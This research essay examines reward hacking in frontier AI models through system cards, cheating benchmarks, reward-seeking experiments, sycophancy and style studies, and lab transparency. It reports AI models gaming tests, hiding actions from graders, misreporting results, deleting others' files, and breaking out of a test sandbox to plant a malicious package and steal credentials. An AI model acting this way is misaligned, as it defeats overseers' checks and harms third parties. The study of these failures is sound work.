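Anthropic's early concern was models gaming test suites. Taucher (2025), in a forum post, quotes the May 2025 system card for Claude 4, which describes two typical hacks. In hard-coding, the model writes a program that outputs the values the tests expect. In special-casing, it writes a solution too narrow to work on other inputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to do both.

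Anthropic introduced the impossible coding problems in the card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and updated the desktop test for Mythos Preview two months later. Because the tests keep changing, the cards mostly support comparisons between neighbouring models, not a single trend from 3.7 Sonnet to the present. In those comparisons, Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors.

Anthropic has since looked more closely at what its models represent internally about their graders. The Mythos Preview card reports a few training episodes in which the model reasoned about how a grader would score its work without writing that reasoning down. In one, it reasoned about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked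 whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior.

The last two findings appear in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which also cites OpenAI's system card for a preview of GPT-5.6 as evidence that models reason explicitly about what a grader will reward. Since a grader can be learned or programmatic, none of this evidence is specific to learned rewards.

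For the newest card, which covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026), Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model regarded an audit scenario as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

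### A range from 0.8% to 62.8%

A developer's own tests rarely allow comparisons with its competitors. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such comparisons in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward-hacking benchmark in which 20 models carry out ordinary agent tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

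*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
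|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between top and bottom is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

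At least two companies can therefore train capable agents that rarely cheat on tasks like these, so frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of heavy RL. But if the remedy were easy and well known, every developer would presumably use it on every model, and Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Developers seem able to solve this problem with enough work, at least in these scenarios, but many seem not to have done so yet. Like the figures in the system cards, the rates mostly cover agents that get around checks or cross boundaries, for example by deleting another team's file, which is different from exploiting a judge's preference for long answers.

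In another outside test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but they cheated in 37.1% of those passes, for example by looking up a published solution. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Increasingly stern warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more often under some warnings. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic reported near-perfect scores on another set of hacking exercises in its system card for Opus 4.6 without auditing them for cheating. Reward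 hacking can therefore inflate the capability scores in a system card as well as the model's training reward.

Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set.

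### Why a falling rate is weak evidence

A model's cheating rate can fall because the model has become more honest, or for other reasons, such as being able to solve more tasks without cheating. Anthropic's impossible problems rule out that second explanation, because even a more capable model can't solve them honestly.

A model that recognizes the test is harder to deal with. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into a shortcut, then added one line to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low rate for Fable 5.2 on any recognizable test could understate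 how often it cheats elsewhere. Keeping the scenarios private doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognize that a scenario is a test without having seen it before.

On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in roughly 30%, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score. The rate depends on the choice of tasks. The remaining cheating was also hard to spot. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some honest solutions, but then found that Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code. If exploits keep getting more complex, as MIRI's review suggests, graders may miss more of them.

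Nearly all of these tests also use one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Models that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Developers increasingly run agents in large teams, and a low cheating rate in single-agent tests may be a poor predictor of how those teams behave.

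### Learning to please the grader

A model may also act honestly only because it expects a grader to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of their examples, a model had to produce a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4.

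Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead. They wrote synthetic news articles, textbooks and papers about a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then asked both copies to write code and calculated

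grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, a gap of 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both would have a gap near zero. Using two copies is important because merely mentioning comprehensions in the documents might make any model use them more.

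Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap stayed small and changed much less.

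They repeated the test for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. The early checkpoint behaved similarly whatever the documents had taught it about the grader. The late checkpoint was much more likely to keep its promise if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty.

The measurement seems to work. When Redwood Research trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards, the model's average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. On short Python tasks, models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each had their largest gap in favour of the party they were trained to please.

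The o3 results are limited evidence about current products because OpenAI released o3 in 2025 and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model gets. But such training may not remove the problem, since a reward-seeking model could learn only that graders now reward honesty. It would then score as well as an honest model whenever it recognized that it was being tested.

Reward-seeking could also make learned rewards stop being useful earlier in training. The small policies in the CHERRL experiments took hundreds of steps to discover by chance that their judge rewarded self-praise. A policy that reasons about what the judge probably rewards might try self-praise much earlier. Gao and colleagues expected that this kind of strategic behaviour might break their scaling laws. Højmark and colleagues didn't test how quickly reward-seeking models exploit a judge, so the earlier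 exploitation is a conjecture.

### Audits that gave no warning

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as very low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reported "no new concerning alignment properties". Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four such incidents, all in capture-the-flag tests of a kind the company regularly runs before a release. In these tests, the model has to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one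 of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its system cards had described milder versions of the same behaviour, including reckless actions by Mythos Preview. But the company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

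Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging, but 30% is high for a model whose system card had listed no new concerns two months earlier. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may not apply to real systems.

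The incidents show how far a model's behaviour can depart from its audit results in situations its developer didn't think to test. As far as anyone knows, they weren't failures of a learned reward. But a habit learned from a judge could also appear only in untested situations, and it would be less conspicuous than a break-in.

Few of the statements in the cards bear on learned rewards, and the clearest one concerns a model in use rather than in training.

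| Card | Statement | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, quoted by Taucher | Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hard-code answers and special-case tests | Verifiers |
| Mythos Preview | The model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a warning | Verifiers |
| Mythos Preview | The model tried to bypass network restrictions in 0.05% of training episodes | Neither directly; the flaw was in the environment |
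| Mythos Preview | An earlier version tried prompt injection on an LLM judge | Learned rewards, though not during training |
| Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues | A monitor detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes | Possibly both; a grader can be a network or a program |
| Mythos 5.2, quoted by cheema | Awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Neither |

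## What style and regressions in released models can show

Users often blame a chatbot's odd habits on "too much RLHF", a label that Lambert says people have attached to many model releases. A released model is one of the few pieces of evidence about a closed lab's rewards that anyone can examine directly, but most of its habits have several possible causes.

How far a habit should change an outsider's mind depends on its likelihood ratio:

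LR = P(sign | the model gamed a learned reward) / P(sign | it did not)

A habit that is common among models that gamed a learned reward is poor evidence of gaming if it is also common among other models. The percentages in this example are made up. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a model gamed its reward, or odds of 1 to 1, and then notices that the model overuses a stock phrase. If 60% of models that gamed a learned reward would have such a habit, and 40% of other models would too, the outsider should multiply the odds by the ratio of the two, 1.5, which raises the probability to only 60%. Now suppose the phrase appears almost exclusively in one mode, which the lab trained with a separate reward. If 30% of the models that gamed a reward would show this pattern but only 3% of the others would, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises from 50% to 91%.

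Several weak signs together are also weaker evidence than they seem. Six signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the outsider's estimate from 50% to 92% if they were independent. But a model trained on another chatbot's answers can pick up their length, lists and favorite words all at once, and those signs would not be independent.

### Length and formatting

To test whether a reward could have caused a habit, researchers can edit the habit into an answer and see whether the score rises. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with four open reward models and three commercial LLM judges. A language model rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, flattery, vagueness or jargon. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. People compared 100 pairs for each feature.

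The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People liked the lists about as much, so a reward that matched their taste perfectly would also encourage lists. Heavy formatting is therefore weak evidence of gaming, at least until it reaches the level in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, where half of all answers became lists. Vagueness and jargon would be better evidence, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority about them more than half the time. But they are much harder for an outsider to count.

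Long responses can also have causes other than overoptimization. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Claude Opus 4.7 is quite verbose, which makes it smarter on hard problems.

### Flattery and caveats

There is some direct evidence that learned rewards increase flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models often favor agreement with a user's false belief, and that a model was more sycophantic after RL than before. But reward models vary widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five of them abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one, and the rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9%, depending on the model and the set of questions.

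The best evidence against blaming the reward for sycophancy comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), which tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. Each checkpoint received a conversation in which the assistant had given a verdict on a moral question and the user then disagreed. Most lineages already gave way to users before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of a user's disagreement on the chance of a reversal rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when instruction-style data was introduced late in pretraining. Between the end of pretraining and the released model, the effect typically changed by about 11 points, in either direction.

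Post-training had much more influence on which questions led a model to reverse its verdict. For one Tülu 3 model, using the checkpoint from its own preference-training stage reduced the remaining error in predicting this pattern by 85%, compared with 19% for a model trained differently from the same base. An outsider who knows only that a model often reverses its verdicts therefore knows little about its rewards. Huang and Cai measured reversed verdicts rather than praise, so their result may not extend to the gushing tone of the 2025 GPT-4o update.

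There is less evidence on excess caveats, and it suggests that ordinary reward models are probably not the cause. Lambert notes that preference data can give too much weight to sounding confident, which would discourage caveats. A model that hedges everything may instead have gamed a special reward for honesty, as Claude Mythos Preview did during training, or its developer may have wanted caution. In 2023, Claude 2.1 refused to explain how to kill Python processes on a server. Lambert thinks blaming the training method for such refusals is inaccurate, because they also reflected the developers' guidelines for the training data and the system prompt.

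### Stock words and sentence patterns

Word counts allow a cleaner comparison. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 scientific abstracts. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been post-trained, including with preference training. The post-trained version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did.

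Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters reward such words. They recruited people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. The raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. RL can amplify even a preference that small. But when that version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, so their preferences don't obviously explain the rise of "nuanced", the word whose use grew most. The earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) also found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from other overused words, possibly because they have learned to associate it with chatbots.

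The two Llama versions also differ in their supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward discount this because instruction fine-tuning isn't known to cause word overuse, but a study of a sentence pattern suggests that fine-tuning can contribute to similar habits. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. In just over half of the models' uses, the contrast was correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X.

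Peng and colleagues found several signs that learned rewards encourage the pattern:

- Even where the contrast was unnecessary, three of five public reward models preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference, and the fifth favored the reverse order.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, acting as LLM judges, preferred answers that kept an uncalled-for contrast to answers that dropped it, though GPT-6.1 Sol did so only slightly. Neither liked the pattern any more when the context called for it.
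- In two public preference datasets, the preferred answers were 15% and 27% more likely to contain it than the rejected ones.

The pattern became more common in all five open model families during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. It rose again in both families that had a preference-trained checkpoint, which suggests that imitation and preference training both contribute. But ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the pattern less than people do, so the published training data can't by itself explain the much higher rates in commercial models.

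How often a model uses em dashes depends heavily on its developer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) told models to avoid them and counted how many remained per 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 still used 9.1, DeepSeek V3 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used none. The paper suggests that pretraining data creates the tendency and human feedback sets its strength, but acknowledges that the counts reflect all of a company's post-training decisions together. The counts also partly measure how well each model follows instructions.

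Reduced variety is the hardest of these habits to interpret. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work finding that preference training narrows the range of a model's outputs, but RL concentrates a policy on high-scoring answers even when the reward is perfect. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight Gemma and Llama models with their pretrained versions, and all eight reused sentence structures more after tuning. In Llama 3.2 1B, the rate rose from 16% to 26%. But after an adjustment for the size of the structures, the tuned models were less likely than the pretrained ones to reuse them. The comparison also covers all of the tuning together, so it can't isolate the effect of a learned reward.

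### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Developers may also choose a style because it wins votes. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that statistically adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking.

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted by Willison (2025), gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the model they could download lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the variant's match-ups. It said Meta should have been clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference",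 in a statement Willison reproduces. The ordinary release later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized ones. Yann LeCun, then leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). The leaderboard may be partly responsible, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that accumulated concessions to large providers had made it less reliable.

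In the published match-ups, the variant gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Yet adjusting for style lowered it only from second place to fifth (The Decoder, 2025). The remaining gap to 32nd could come from better answers or from stylistic features that the adjustment left out. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), an analysis by Arena, extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone. Answers with a positive tone got more votes even after adjusting for formatting, and the Llama variant was among the models that dropped in rank. Chen and colleagues caution that cheerful answers may also be better.

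The dispute is good evidence that a company can tune a model to voters' taste and rise far in the rankings. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because LMArena didn't say in its statement how Meta customized the variant. If Meta did use a reward model, that model evidently predicted votes well, and the weakness would be in using votes to measure quality, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

### The Claude Code false alarm

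A model that seems to get worse after release is even easier to misread. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had gotten worse. Users said it felt less intelligent and was forgetful, repetitive and prone to odd choices. Repetition is a symptom of overoptimization, so it would have been reasonable to suspect the training.

On April 23 Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products. On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It restored the old setting on April 7, after users said they preferred the more intelligent version.

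The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was an attempt to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

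The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's staff and tests couldn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions. Even with full access to the code, Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug's cause.

An outsider's one good test of the training explanation was to compare the same model in Claude Code and in the API, through which developers use Claude directly. None of the changes affected the API, so the model should have done as well there as before. Worse results in Claude Code alone would have suggested that the product, rather than training, was the cause.

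### Signs that separate the causes

A habit is most informative when it appears in only one rewarded condition, because copied data would be unlikely to affect that condition alone. The clearest example is ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. The system prompt could also have caused them, and an outsider could test this by giving the same prompt to a model that never trained with that reward.

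A habit that grows across checkpoints during RL or preference training is also useful evidence of overoptimization. Growth during supervised fine-tuning suggests that the model is imitating its training data, although the imitated answers may come from a model that was itself overoptimized. Closed labs rarely release such checkpoints, and successive public models are a poor substitute because their data and prompts also change.

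If a public reward model scores the habit highly, a learned reward could have encouraged it. But the lab may have used a different reward model, and public ones disagree, as they did on "not X, but Y". Testing the lab's own released models as judges may give better evidence, since labs often use their models to grade training outputs.

### Why a clean style proves little

Failing to find a sign of gaming can be weak evidence against it, even when finding the sign would be strong evidence for it. In the earlier example, 70% of the models that gamed a reward wouldn't confine the phrase to one mode, compared with 97% of the other models. Finding that a model doesn't confine the phrase to one mode therefore lowers the probability of gaming only from 50% to 42%.

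Labs also remove habits that people complain about. Given the same instruction to avoid em dashes, GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used 0.3. Removing a visible habit can push a model towards a less visible one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a public reward model with a length penalty.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest penalty |
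|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. RL without the penalty hadn't changed confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A user would have seen that the model had stopped rambling. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. Developers have to examine what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward, and track several behaviors at once.

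Style is least informative about the kind of overoptimization that limits capability, because a lab that stops training as soon as gold reward peaks may stop before the model develops odd habits.

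## Why frontier labs disclose little about rewards

A lab that stopped a training run because gold reward had peaked could show this with a single chart. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish such charts for their flagship models. They also omit most of what an outsider would need to reconstruct one, such as the rewards they used and their weights, the number of steps in a run, how often they refreshed a reward model, and which runs they abandoned. Anthropic made a rare exception when it disclosed that it had discarded three days of the Mythos Preview run, but it gave no step counts or reward weights.

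The secrecy extends well beyond rewards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed how openly AI developers describe their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers made several of the 100 indicators stricter and added four companies, including DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The scores are also a year old and describe models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Google submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The index covers many subjects besides training, so it measures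 general secrecy better than secrecy about rewards.

### The reasons labs give

Labs say that they withhold training details because of competition. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI declined to describe the model's training method, data or size, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

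Anthropic applied this policy in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

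Neither company was explaining why it withholds details about rewards specifically, but the competitive argument plausibly applies to them. A good reward model takes a lot of expert labelling and many rounds of repair, and a rival can't see it by using the finished product. Competitors could also learn from a rival's failures. For example, a lab that knew which version of an honesty reward had taught Mythos Preview to add too many caveats could avoid the same mistake.

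The argument justifies withholding recipes much better than withholding results, though. DeepSeek disclosed that it limited R1's training with reward models to 400 steps, and nobody could build its reward models from that number alone. Distillation isn't a strong reason for secrecy either, because a company can collect a model's outputs and imitate them without knowing anything about the rewards.

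Anthropic's point about malicious actors applies to only a few details. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a model once overused disclaimers. The exact text that fools an LLM judge would be more useful, since it might also fool a monitor built from the same model.

Withholding details from competitors also makes it harder for labs to learn from each other's safety work. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about this work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is very difficult, both socially and legally. Researchers at AI companies told Cotra that they read other labs' system cards to see how those labs handle problems like alignment training, but the cards usually aren't detailed enough to help much. If one lab has found a reliable way to keep a judge from rewarding flattery, the others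 may have to rediscover it.

### The reasons outsiders infer

Legal risk may also discourage disclosure, although the statements above don't mention it. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic had also filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes. A lawyer might well advise a company in this position against publishing a candid post about a reward that went wrong.

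Legal risk can't explain much of the silence, however. The investigation began only in summer 2026, and labs had been withholding details of their training, including reward curves, for years. Anthropic also published its account of the February rollback on August 31, while already under heavy scrutiny. Legal risk probably affects the wording of such posts more than whether labs publish reward curves.

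Another possible reason is that there is no agreement on what to measure. Cotra makes this argument about the risk of losing control of AI, where there are no settled methods and companies' claims are too imprecise to verify. Learned rewards have the same problem, since neither RL steps nor KL divergence is a common unit across labs. But a lab can publish a useful trend without a common unit. In November 2026, OpenAI released years of data on how well its base models predict unseen text, using its own code as the test. The figures are not directly comparable with other companies', but Mowshowitz (2026) still called the release an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

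The law gives labs little reason to publish more. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The framework and the risk assessments deal with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition would normally exclude an update that flatters users or a run that ended early because its reward had stopped working. Developers may also redact trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach and doesn't require developers to publish their rewards either.

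The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", which could reasonably include a description of the rewards. The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the same points. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the code only encourages them to consider making it public. So a regulator could already learn more about rewards than anyone else outside the labs, although the wording doesn't clearly call for reward curves or a list of failed runs. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend, with recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favoring private disclosure.

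### Which failures become public

Labs have tended to explain a reward after something else drew attention to it. OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o's flattery after users complained, and about the goblins after they became a running joke. Anthropic described the rollback six months after it happened, in a post prompted by its models' break-ins.

Selective disclosure distorts the public record. Suppose a lab has 40 problems with rewards in a year, catches 36 during training and releases models with the other four. If it publishes accounts of two that reached users and one that didn't, outsiders see three cases, two-thirds of which reached users, when the true share is a tenth. They would underestimate how often reward problems occur and overestimate how often the lab fails to catch them during training.

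Labs also find it easier to write about problems they understand than about runs that got worse for unexplained reasons. Each of these posts identifies a cause and lists fixes. The public cases therefore probably make reward problems look easier to diagnose than they are.

The number of cases a company publishes is a poor guide to how it compares with others. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote all three of these accounts, but their newest models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

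Some disclosures don't fit the pattern. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot described their difficulties in ordinary technical reports, and Anthropic also covers training faults in its periodic risk reports. According to the list of topics in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition has sections on exposing the model's reasoning to grading pressure and on training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. A regular report is less subject to this selection than a post-mortem, because the company has to publish one whether or not there has been a scandal.

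A lab's silence about its rewards is weak evidence of whether overoptimization still limits its post-training. Labs are just as quiet about compute and data, where nobody suspects them of hiding a failure, and a lab with a superb reward model has reasons to keep quiet, as does one that struggles to keep its judges working.

Silence is slight evidence against any lab having completely solved the problem. A lab could announce that its judge had stayed reliable for 10,000 steps without explaining how it built the judge, and the announcement would impress customers and recruits. Suppose three in ten labs with a complete solution would make such an announcement, and no other lab would. An outsider who initially put the chance that a particular lab had solved the problem at 50% should then lower it to about 41% after hearing nothing.

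### What outside reviewers have been allowed to publish

Reviewers with access to unpublished material could reduce this uncertainty. In one of METR's reviews of Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues examined the company's August claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

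The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic didn't use its power to veto or redact the review, and they didn't change any conclusions during the company's checks.

Anthropic's public and private claims about research speed differed in a similar way. According to Brinsa, the public report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Neither case concerns rewards, and two examples from one company don't establish a rule. But in both, the unpublished evidence was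 less reassuring than the published version, so a brief public statement that reward hacking is under control deserves some caution.

Private access doesn't guarantee good evidence either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

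### Evaluators inside the labs

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff now have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require narrow redactions. METR may disclose when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers of the November study therefore knew that important evidence was missing, but they couldn't judge that evidence themselves.

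OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organizations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

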